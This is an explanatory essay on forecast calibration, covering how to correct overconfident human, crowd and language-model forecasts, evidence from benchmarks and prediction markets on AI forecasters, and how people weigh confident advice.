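For the forecaster whose 90% forecasts came true 70% of the time, the slope *b* is about 0.39. If she now says 97%, the log-odds are 3.48. Multiplying by *b* gives 1.34, which corresponds to a probability of 79%.

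| Stated probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 60% | 54% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 97% | 79% |
| 99% | 85% |

Probabilities below 50% move up by the same rule, so 3% becomes 21%. If her record also shows a general lean towards yes or no, the correction should also include the fitted intercept *a*. A client who acts only when the chance of success is above 80% could instead leave the forecasts uncorrected and require a stated probability above 97.3%, which leads to the same decisions.

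Widening overconfident ranges can correct them. If errors follow a bell curve and the ranges are centred correctly, 90% ranges that contain the outcome only 60% of the time need to be about twice as wide.

This forecaster's slope comes entirely from her forecasts of 90% and 10%, so using it to correct her 97% forecast assumes that she exaggerates to the same degree at more extreme probabilities. That assumption can be wrong, as it was in the Good Judgment Project. A slope fitted to the 95% forecasts there would have corrected a 99% forecast to 97%, but even forecasts of complete certainty came true only 84% of the time.

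Short records are a bigger problem. If seven of ten forecasts at 90% come true, the slope is 0.39, and a stated 97% is corrected to 79%. If eight come true, the slope is 0.63, and 97% is corrected to 90%. Even with 100 forecasts, a 95% confidence interval for her slope runs from about 0.19 to 0.58, so the right correction for 97% could be anywhere from 66% to 88%. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a paper on teaching calibration, notes that measuring one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgments.

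When a forecaster has a short record, it is better to shrink their estimated slope towards the average for similar forecasters. Suppose similar forecasters have an average slope of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The slope of 0.39 estimated from ten forecasts has a standard error of about 0.3, so it gets a bit less than a third of the weight. The combined slope is about 0.6, which turns a forecast of 97% into 89%.

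A correction can also become outdated. The forecaster may move on to harder questions, or hear about the correction and start stating 70% where she used to state 90%. Applying the old slope would then reduce her correct 70% to 58%. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a simple, continually updated procedure that replaces each stated probability with how often the event has happened so far when that probability was stated. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon, 2024) presents a method that guarantees calibration however the data change, even if somebody is trying to defeat the forecasts. Such guarantees apply to a long run of forecasts, so a decision made just after conditions change may still rest on an outdated correction.

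### Averaging independent forecasts

Recalibration leaves a forecaster's noise in place, but averaging several forecasts can remove much of it. Suppose each forecaster's estimates of sales are 10 units too high on average and have noise with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows the mean squared error of their average:

| Forecasters | Independent noise | Noise with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
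| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 125 | 163 |
| 16 | 106 | 153 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 150 |

The error never falls below 100, the square of the bias the forecasters share. If their noise is correlated, for example because they read the same report or talked before answering, part of the noise remains too. An organisation should therefore collect forecasts before the forecasters discuss them, and prefer forecasters who use different sources.

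Forecasters who seem independent may make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three language models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the errors are equally large, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces the error variance by only about 15% compared with using one model. Some correlation is unavoidable because the same unexpected events affect every forecaster's accuracy.

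Adding forecasters can make an average worse if the new ones are bad enough. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between professional forecasters and AI forecasting bots. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them.

### Why an average can be too cautious

An average of forecasts can also be less certain than the evidence justifies. Suppose an event has a 50% chance before anyone looks into it, and two forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence should say 84%, which is the result of doubling the average's log-odds. If both had found the same evidence, 70% would already be correct, and raising it would make the forecast overconfident.

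The right multiplier therefore depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, which is rarely known. It also depends on how overconfident each forecaster is, since that overconfidence offsets the caution that averaging introduces. In practice, the multiplier can be estimated by fitting a slope to the record of past averages. A slope above 1 means the averages should be more extreme. A slope fitted to one member's forecasts would not give the right correction for the group's average.

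Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, cite a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that averages of calibrated forecasts are generally not calibrated themselves. They also give an example that no multiplier can fix. Suppose two calibrated forecasters predict rain over 30 days:

| Days | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Average | Actual frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
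| 1–10 | 33% | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| 11–20 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| 21–30 | 67% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

A 50% forecast has log-odds of zero, so multiplying its log-odds by any number leaves it at 50%. But someone who compares both forecasts can work out from their calibration alone that it never rains when both are 33%. Few real cases are this simple, but with a long enough record it is worth checking what happens when two forecasters disagree.

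### A million forecasts from collective platforms

Many decision-makers can get a combined forecast without assembling a group. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a probability of about 70%. Metaculus instead collects probabilities from its users and combines them.

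Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues examined 1,014,122 forecasts from these four platforms in a 2026 study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). The forecasts covered ten years and twelve domains, with horizons ranging from hours to years. *The knowability of the future*, the study's preprint, reports that events assigned a *p*% probability happened about *p*% of the time. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate later mainly because participants got better at telling which events would happen.

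The platforms did well overall but made systematic errors in some domains. They overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of events involving elections. Because the errors in each domain run in one direction, the correction should shift the log-odds by a constant rather than multiply them. Suppose that conflicts a platform puts at 30% happen 20% of the time. Subtracting 0.54 from the log-odds corrects this, and the same subtraction turns a stated 60% into 47%. The size of any real adjustment should come from the record for that kind of question, with allowance for the fact that one war can generate dozens of contracts whose outcomes are related.

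In *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, Tabarrok (2026) wrote of the markets' overall calibration, "Can't beat that." Decker (2026) objected in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that a perfectly calibrated market can still reveal nothing. That is true, but calibration still matters to someone who has to act on a price.

Crowd forecasts can still be too cautious at the extremes. *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?* found that Metaculus's crowd overestimated the chances of events it considered very unlikely and underestimated the chances of those it considered nearly certain. The essay connects this with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat risk, but combining forecasts could produce the same pattern even if the individual forecasters had no such tendency.

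### Asking the question differently

If there is no record to recalibrate from and nobody else to ask, a better question may still produce a better forecast. Instead of asking for a 90% range, one can list intervals that cover every possible outcome and ask for the probability of each. A planner who would have said that sales will be between 9,000 and 11,000 might answer:

| Sales | Probability |
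|---|---|
| Below 4,000 | 3% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 7% |
| 6,000–8,000 | 15% |
| 8,000–10,000 | 25% |
| 10,000–12,000 | 25% |
| 12,000–14,000 | 15% |
| 14,000–16,000 | 7% |
| Above 16,000 | 3% |

If the probability is spread evenly within each interval, her 90% range is about 4,600 to 15,400. Her answers imply only a 25% chance that sales will fall between 9,000 and 11,000.

The naive sampling theory suggests that assigning probabilities to given intervals should help, because people are less overconfident when they judge a given range than when they produce one. Ren and Croson used a procedure of this kind to reduce overprecision in their second stocking experiment. The method won't correct a forecast centred in the wrong place, and the answers can depend on the intervals offered. People tend to put some probability on every interval they see, so a list that runs to 50,000 units may produce a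 range that is too wide.

Comparable cases give a forecaster a firmer starting point than her memory. Suppose regulators approved 28 of 40 similar drugs on time. She should start at 70%, and can justify 95% only if her evidence about this drug is about eight times as likely to appear if it will be approved on time as if it won't. Asking her whether the evidence is that strong often reveals more than asking whether she feels sure. The method's weakness is that an optimist can usually find a favorable set of cases, so it is safer to choose them before anyone has proposed a forecast.

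A forecaster can also list reasons why she might be wrong, which should help if Moore is right that overprecision comes from failing to consider them. Suppose a manager is 95% sure of launching on time. When asked what could go wrong, she gives a 10% chance that a supplier is late, an 8% chance that certification fails and a 5% chance that key staff leave. If these risks are independent and any one would delay the launch, the chance of launching on time is 79%. If they tend to occur together, it could be as high as 90%. Unlisted risks would lower either figure, but listing many remote risks at a few per cent each could make her much too pessimistic.

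For complicated judgments, Kahneman and his co-authors recommend assessing the parts separately and leaving the overall judgment until last. Suppose an analyst scores a proposed product on demand, cost, competition and timing, and each score has an error with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are independent, the error in the average score has a standard deviation of 5. If a good first impression raises all four scores, giving their errors a correlation of 0.6, that standard deviation is 8.4. The four scores will also agree more closely, which is likely to make the analyst more confident even though the average is less accurate. Having a different person assess each part helps keep the errors independent. The method can fail if the parts leave out something important, or if someone who has already decided adjusts the scores to fit.

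Sood's complaint that the book's recommendations rest on weak research is a reason to try these techniques on past cases before relying on them.

### Training forecasters

The best-known success is the Good Judgment Project's tournament training, which taught several of these habits together. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that the training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group, consistently over four years. Using their model, Satopää and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to less noise.

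The tournament's forecasters were also well calibrated overall. Moore and colleagues found that as information came in, the forecasters' confidence rose at about the same rate as their accuracy. But this can't all be attributed to the training, because the project also designed its questions, teams and methods of collecting forecasts to improve accuracy.

Showing people their scores is less promising. Martin and Mandel (2025) ran two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants, for *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration of Confidence*. Participants chose which of two urban areas had more people and rated how sure they were. One group learned whether each answer was right. People in another group also received a score that penalized misplaced confidence, and learned after each block of questions whether they had been over- or underconfident overall.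 Neither group's calibration improved. People who were more willing to consider evidence against their own views were better calibrated, but they didn't improve either.

Other kinds of feedback have worked better. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that feedback on people's performance reduced their overconfidence. Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023), in *Automated calibration training for forecasters*, automated individual feedback and tested it on baseball predictions and a more controlled forecasting task. Automation matters because much of the successful earlier training needed long sessions with an experienced instructor, which few organisations will pay for.

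Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts of American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training took under 30 minutes and modestly reduced overconfidence. The researchers describe the study as exploratory, and the result relies on comparing matched students, so it is weaker evidence than Martin and Mandel's.

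One possible reason for the mixed results is that people can see from a score how badly they did, but not what to do differently on the next question, whereas the tournament training gave forecasters a procedure. The tasks also differed, and someone who knows little about the populations of foreign cities has little to work with except a general feeling of confidence.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* suggests that even successful training may teach less than it appears to. In its experiment, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a type associated with cancer. They then practised with predictions from an AI model that was right about 94% of the time, and afterwards judged new images without it. One group saw probabilities that were more cautious than the model's accuracy justified. Its members became much less overconfident, with their log-odds slope rising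 from 0.29 to 0.55. Calibration barely changed in two other groups, one that saw well-calibrated, highly certain probabilities and one that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers.

The first group didn't become noticeably better than the others at telling the two kinds of cell apart. Its members had apparently learned to be less certain in general, but not which images they should be more certain about. An employer with a good record of their judgments could have achieved much the same by multiplying the log-odds. This kind of training is more useful for people who must act on their own judgments immediately, such as doctors in an emergency. The experiment took place in a single session, so it can't show whether the improvement lasts.

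### Checking that the correction worked

A correction should be tested on forecasts that were not used to choose it. Better calibration alone does not show that the correction has improved the forecasts. Foster and Hart point out that a forecaster can always make her calibration error as small as she likes, so they recommend judging expertise by the Brier score. Marx, Zalouk and Ermon warn in *Calibration by Distribution Matching* (2023) that recalibrating forecasts afterwards can make them less sharp, meaning less specific about what will happen.

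Suppose a grower tests two ways of correcting frost forecasts on 400 new nights, 100 at each of four forecast probabilities. Frost came on 81% of the nights forecast at 95%, 67% of those at 80%, 33% of those at 20% and 19% of those at 5%. One correction halves the log-odds of each forecast. The other replaces both high forecasts with 74% and both low ones with 26%. Protecting a tree costs £25, and frost kills an unprotected tree worth £100.

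| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Cost per tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.0183 | 0.0625 | 0.2058 | £25.50 |
| Log-odds halved | 0.0000 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | £23.50 |
| Two levels only | 0.0000 | 0.0576 | 0.1924 | £25.00 |
| Always 50% | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.2500 | £25.00 |

Both corrections remove the calibration error, but the one with only two levels is no more useful to this grower than always forecasting 50%, because she protects every tree every night with either forecast. Training can cause a similar loss. *The effects of feedback and training on the performance* (1992) found that people who received feedback on their calibration and discrimination started using fewer different probabilities.

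Which correction is best depends on the decision. If protection cost £50, the grower would make the same choices with the original forecasts as with either correction, and they would cost £38 a tree. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* describes a stricter test, which compares two sets of forecasts at every threshold. It recalibrates both sets, so that a general change in certainty can't count as an improvement, then checks whether one is more spread out than the other across the whole scale. If it is, and the averages are equal, nobody would do better with the less spread-out set. Someone with only one or two thresholds can just compare the costs of her own decisions.

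When she does, only the forecasts that the correction moves across her threshold count as evidence. At £25, halving the log-odds changes the grower's action only on the 100 nights forecast at 20%, and frost came on 33 of those. If the true chance had been exactly 25%, so that protecting the trees saved nothing, she would have seen 33 or more frosts slightly less than one time in twenty.

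## How well calibrated algorithmic forecasts are

An algorithmic forecast comes from a statistical rule, a machine-learning model or a language model. *Noise* argues for rules largely because they are consistent. Unlike the insurance company's underwriters, a fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same case. This removes one source of error, but the rule's probabilities can still be wrong. A rule that gives every applicant a 99% chance of repaying a loan is consistent, but it is badly overconfident if 10% of them default.

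### Why a consistent rule can be overconfident

One common cause of poor calibration is overfitting, which means fitting a rule to chance patterns in past data. Suppose a lender divides 1,000 past borrowers into 100 groups of ten by age, job and region, and uses each group's default rate as the forecast for new borrowers in that group. Suppose also that every borrower has a 20% chance of defaulting, whatever their age, job or region. By luck, about 11 groups will have had no defaults and about 12 will have had four or more. The rule will forecast 0% for some new borrowers and at least 40% for others, when the right forecast for all of them is 20%. The rule gives the same forecasts each time it is run, so a noise audit would not detect these errors.

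A rule can also go out of date. If a recession doubles every borrower's odds of default, 18% of borrowers with a forecast of 10% will default, as will 67% of those with a forecast of 50%. The rule still ranks borrowers as well as before, so checking its discrimination alone would not reveal the problem.

The way developers train language models can also make them less well calibrated. A model first learns to predict text, and developers then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after tuning, using multiple-choice exam questions. Tuning raised the share of correct answers by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised the expected calibration error, the average gap between probabilities and observed frequencies,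 from about 0.06 to 0.19. One suggested reason is that the training rewards confident answers whether or not they are right.

### How noise returns with language models

A language model normally picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so it can give two different forecasts for the same question. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, in which several copies of a language model search the news and forecast independently. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140. Because the gain comes entirely from variation between runs, these figures imply that one run typically differs from the system's average forecast by about 7 percentage points. Runs differ partly because of random word choice, but a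 run can also miss a key article or start from the wrong base rate.

Developers can switch off the randomness in a model's choice of words, but the wording of the prompt still affects its answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models an answer to a question and asked for the percentage chance that it was correct. Confidence averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which tested forecasts of the words executives would use on earnings calls, also lists sensitivity to the prompt as a limitation. A company that always uses the same prompt won't notice this effect.

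### The KalshiBench results

The most alarming figures on language models' calibration come from KalshiBench, published in December 2025 in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025). Five models answered 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi about events in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. They received each question and its rules but no news. Newer models have since replaced all five.

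| Model | Published calibration error | Average confidence in its answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% |

The published error for GPT-5.2 is probably much too high. Each model had to answer yes or no and then give the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it was almost certainly giving its confidence in its answer instead. The scoring therefore counted a correct "no" given with 95% confidence as a large error. When GPT-5.2 gave a number above 90, its answers were right about 72% of the time, but the published calibration table lists 34%. Three of the other models seem to have made the same mistake less often.

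The last two columns of the table avoid this problem. They still show overconfidence in every model, but the gap is 15 points for GPT-5.2 and 16 for Qwen3. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning worsens calibration relies heavily on GPT-5.2's score, so it is doubtful too.

Claude Opus 4.5 appears to have followed the instructions, which makes its calibration table easier to interpret. Its forecasts were too extreme at both ends. Events it put at about 5% happened 19% of the time, and events it put at about 95% happened 70% of the time, though only 20 forecasts were above 90%. Part of its overall error is luck, because with 300 questions spread over ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same probabilities would show an error of about 0.06.

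### Studies from 2026

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, May 2026), a larger study, also found overconfidence. It used 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that closed between August 2025 and January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model by then, had a calibration error of 0.104. The researchers had switched off random word choice, so this error didn't come from sampling noise.

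Calibration also depends on how difficult the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older models, mostly on knowledge and reasoning. The models were overconfident overall, averaging 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but they were underconfident on the easiest tests.

In one test, models were given a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at which the person would die, and stated how likely the guess was to be close. The researchers calculated the true chance from official life tables, so luck couldn't distort the comparison, as it does in many studies of the hard–easy effect. When a guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34% and the true chance was under 10%. Models designed to reason at length had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others. This is further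 evidence against the idea that reasoning harms calibration, although life tables are much more regular than news.

The newest models in these studies looked underconfident. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok, which searched the web and forecast all 104 matches in June and July 2026. The teams they favoured won more often than the forecasts implied, and calibration errors ranged from 0.068 to 0.116.

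A sample of 104 matches is too small to show that newer models are too cautious, because luck alone could easily produce an error of about 0.08. The betting market's favourites also did better than their odds implied, and the models' forecasts followed the market very closely. In a tournament with more upsets, the same forecasts might have looked overconfident.

### Why some forecasting systems hedge too much

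Alur and colleagues reported the opposite problem from Nel and Dai, finding that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, such as 60% when 85% would be right. They attribute this to the training that follows the first stage. Their system therefore multiplies the log-odds of its combined forecast by √3 (about 1.73), which turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%. On the ForecastBench questions, this correction improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

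Averaging tends to make forecasts too cautious, and this may explain the need for the correction more than the models themselves do. Alur and colleagues also applied the correction to the median forecasts of human superforecasters, who had not been trained to sound agreeable, and the best multiplier was 1.72. The best multiplier for the AI system was 2.27, so its forecasts were more cautious than the human medians, but much of the same correction would have improved the human medians too.

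Access to news also matters. On 64 live markets that closed in August 2025, the AIA system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so without search the system must have made many confident, wrong forecasts. Making those forecasts more extreme would have made them even worse. In these studies, models tended to be too extreme when they answered hard questions from memory, while a system that combined well-informed runs was too cautious, so a multiplier that suits one use may be harmful in the other.

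### Accuracy compared with the best human forecasters

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as leading human forecasters on public tests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting platforms, which often require judgment about one-off events. Earlier that year, the institute had extrapolated that overall parity would come in November.

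Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' predictions date from 2024. It also pointed out that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated their predictions little, whereas they normally debate and revise them. Both objections are reasonable. The institute itself warns that its statistical method for comparing old human forecasts with new AI ones becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

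Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. A forum analysis by Dominus (2026) found that none of ForecastBench's 527 entrants, including the superforecasters' median, had demonstrably beaten market prices by August, after allowing for the number of comparisons.

The company's other example is less persuasive. Before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of an interest-rate cut at 100%, while an AI system's forecast fell below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but one outcome can't show that 100% was the right probability.

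In Metaculus's tournaments, professionals and bots forecast the same new questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. This avoids both the old baseline and the risk of bots copying their human competitors. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. Wilson reports that the summer gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had argued that they couldn't compete.

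A gap that isn't statistically significant could still be real. Metaculus estimated that the spring results, based on 99 questions, were compatible with anything from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. The average also combined yes-or-no questions, on which the bots did worse, with numerical ones, on which they did better, though the samples were small.

### Why equal accuracy does not settle calibration

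Two forecasters can have the same Brier score and be safe for different uses. Suppose half of all events happen. A human team forecasts either 70% or 30% and is perfectly calibrated, so its score is 0.21. An AI system forecasts either 95% or 5%, but the events it puts at 95% happen only 77% of the time, and those it puts at 5% happen 23% of the time. Its score is also 0.21.

A client who gains £20 if an event happens and loses £80 if it doesn't should act only when the chance is above 80%. She rightly does nothing when the human team forecasts 70%, but when the AI system forecasts 95%, she acts and loses £3 on average. Another client, who stands to gain £25 or lose £75, should act only when the chance is above 75%. He earns £2 on average by acting on the system's 95% forecasts, while the human team's forecasts never give him a reason to act.

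The system's forecasts contain more information than the team's. Recalibrating them to 77% and 23% would improve the system's score to 0.18 and stop the first client from losing money. But she can't learn that from a leaderboard that shows only the combined score.

In the World Cup study, models with similar accuracy performed differently when they made decisions. All four agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and their Brier scores were close. Each model also placed virtual bets of up to $100 a match, and returns ranged from an 18% loss for Claude to a 10% profit for Grok. Claude bet against the market's favourite 58% of the time, and Grok 5%. The models placed between 55 and 104 bets each, so luck could account for some of the difference. Still, a company that lets a system act on its own forecasts should test the system's decisions as well as its forecasts.

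### What repeated runs, recalibration and caps gained

Averaging repeated runs improves accuracy but does little for overconfidence. Dai and colleagues tried both averaging and recalibration. They fitted the recalibration to earlier questions, using a form of logistic regression called Platt scaling. The table shows calibration errors on the 1,614 later questions:

| Model | Single forecast | Average of repeated runs | Single forecast, recalibrated |
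|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.104 | 0.100 (3 runs) | 0.034 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.099 (10 runs) | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.111 | 0.097 (10 runs) | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.148 (10 runs) | 0.094 |

Most of the overconfidence was therefore the same from run to run. But when the researchers applied the recalibration to 3,208 Kalshi questions, it increased the errors of the two Qwen models, from 0.097 to 0.148 and from 0.116 to 0.146. A small language model they had trained to read each question and correct the forecast did better, with errors of about 0.06. Alur and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. When they fitted their multiplier to a different set of questions, it achieved only a little over half the gain of the fixed √3.

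In Metaculus's analysis of bots from the first half of 2025, recalibration improved Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The first gain is substantial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimates that the best language models improve by about 0.015 a year, although on different questions.

Combining different bots also helped, as long as the team left out the weaker ones. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored 4.51 points below the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below them. When combining runs of one system, it is hard to improve on a plain average. Alur and colleagues found that a language model asked to pick the best of ten forecasts sometimes chose one of the worst. The model improved on the average only when it could search for facts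 that would settle the disagreements.

A cap limits how extreme a forecast can be, for example by changing anything above 97% to 97%. It protects against occasional blunders, such as a bot treating an open question as already settled. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors heavily, reducing 99.9% to 97% improves the average score if such forecasts are wrong more than about once in 116 times. A cap is compatible with Alur and colleagues' correction, which gained most from forecasts between 60% and 80% and between 20% and 40%.

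The evidence for capping forecasts is only correlational. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after its autumn 2025 tournament, and prize winners who capped their forecasts tended to score higher than those who didn't (a correlation of 0.48). The survey compared many design choices, so chance probably inflated the strongest correlation. Developers who use caps may also be more careful in other ways. A cap of 97% also makes the forecasts useless to anyone who should act only when the probability is above 99%.

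### Checks before relying on an algorithmic forecast

The calibration record has to come from the same system that will make the forecasts. For a language model, the system includes the model version, the prompt, the search tools, the number of runs and any correction applied to the forecasts. If the supplier changes the model, the old record gives only a starting estimate of the new model's calibration.

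A user can also check what the system's numbers mean by asking separately for the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't. If the answers are 90% and 85%, either at least one is wrong or the system is giving its confidence in an answer rather than the probability of the event, as GPT-5.2 apparently did. Asking the same question in several wordings shows how much the forecast depends on the phrasing.

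Live questions are safer than old ones for testing forecasts, because a search on an old question can reveal what happened later. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results leaked later information despite cut-off dates. Their scores barely changed when they accounted for the leaks, but a less careful test could be badly misleading.

The forecasts should then be compared with simple alternatives on the same questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares forecasts with the overall frequency of the event and compares models in pairs. If a market price is available, the system should be more accurate than the price or improve accuracy when combined with it. On 1,610 harder market questions, the AIA system scored worse than the market (0.126 against 0.111), but a weighted average of the two scored better than either (0.106).

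Calibration should be checked on similar questions, especially those with forecasts near the decision threshold. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found that even market prices need different corrections for different subjects and time horizons. But about half of the raw variation in those corrections was estimation error, so each subject's correction should be shrunk towards the overall one.

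### Conditional questions

Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they do something, and here even perfect calibration can mislead. Suppose demand is weak half the time and strong half the time, and a shop's chance of meeting its sales target is:

| Demand | Without a price cut | With a price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 30% |
| Strong | 70% | 80% |

Suppose cutting prices always helps shops meet their targets, but shops cut prices in 80% of weak periods and only 20% of strong ones. Suppose also that shops meet their targets 40% of the time when they cut prices and 60% of the time when they don't. A system that forecasts 40% with a cut and 60% without one is perfectly calibrated, yet a manager who follows it will leave her prices alone even though a cut would help. She should include current demand in her question, or ask what would happen if a coin toss decided whether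 to cut prices. A trial of price cuts in randomly chosen shops would be better evidence than either forecast.

She can also check whether the forecasts are consistent. If the system gives 40% with a price cut and 60% without one, its overall forecast must lie between those figures, so 65% would be inconsistent. Consistent forecasts can still be badly calibrated, and checking calibration takes longer for conditional forecasts because nobody can score them unless the condition occurs. If shops cut prices in one case out of five, it takes 250 forecasts of what will happen after a cut to get 50 that can be scored.

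## Deciding with another's forecast

Even a well-calibrated forecast can lead to a bad decision, because the person who receives it has to judge how far to trust it, and that judgment can be overconfident too. Suppose a manager and her adviser each estimate sales for many products. Their errors are unbiased and independent and follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 10 units for the adviser and 20 for the manager. She should give the adviser's estimate 80% of the weight. The table shows what happens if she misjudges either of them:

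| What she believes | Weight on adviser | Standard deviation of her errors | Standard deviation she expects | Hit rate of her 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth about both | 80% | 8.9 | 8.9 | 90% |
| The adviser's errors are half their real size | 94% | 9.5 | 4.9 | 60% |
| Her own errors are half their real size | 50% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 70% |

Trusting the adviser too much barely affects her estimates here, but it makes her far too sure of them. Trusting herself too much makes her estimates worse than the adviser's alone, and she is still overconfident.

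### Why confident advisers persuade

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various shares would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Price and Stone attribute this to a "confidence heuristic", the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

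It is often reasonable to assume that confident advisers are more accurate, since people tend to be surer of things they know about. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when confidence is unrelated to accuracy. In their second experiment, 377 people estimated the weights of five strangers from photographs, received an adviser's estimate of each and then revised their own. Confident advisers were about 95% sure of their estimates and unconfident ones about 30% sure. In each group, half the advisers were always right and half were always wrong.

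The table shows how far participants moved towards the adviser's estimate, where 100% means adopting it completely:

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 60% |
| Available at a price | 77% | 54% |
| Free | 72% | 63% |

With free feedback, the effect of confidence was no longer statistically significant. Participants moved 82% of the way towards accurate advisers and 53% towards inaccurate ones.

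Without feedback, it makes sense to rely more on someone who claims to be 95% sure than on someone who claims to be 30% sure. More worryingly, confidence discouraged people from checking the advice they relied on most. People could give up one lottery ticket to get feedback on one estimate, and a perfect answer earned two tickets. Only 35% of people with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one.

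False certainty can reduce an adviser's credibility once people discover it. When feedback was free, participants rated the credibility of advisers who were always wrong at an average of 2.4 out of 5 if the advisers were confident and 3.0 if they were unconfident. An organisation can therefore make sounding certain less rewarding by publishing its advisers' records.

Exact numbers can influence people in a similar way to stated confidence. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) found that people considered someone who answered "2,611 miles" more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles", although the two were equally accurate. In their second study, people who received precise advice gave narrower estimates of their own, so an adviser's unnecessary digits can make the recipient overprecise. Both studies were fairly small. Experts may also be harder to impress, since Loschelder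 and colleagues (2016) found that too much precision in a price made experts doubt the competence of the person offering it.

### When moderate confidence seems more expert

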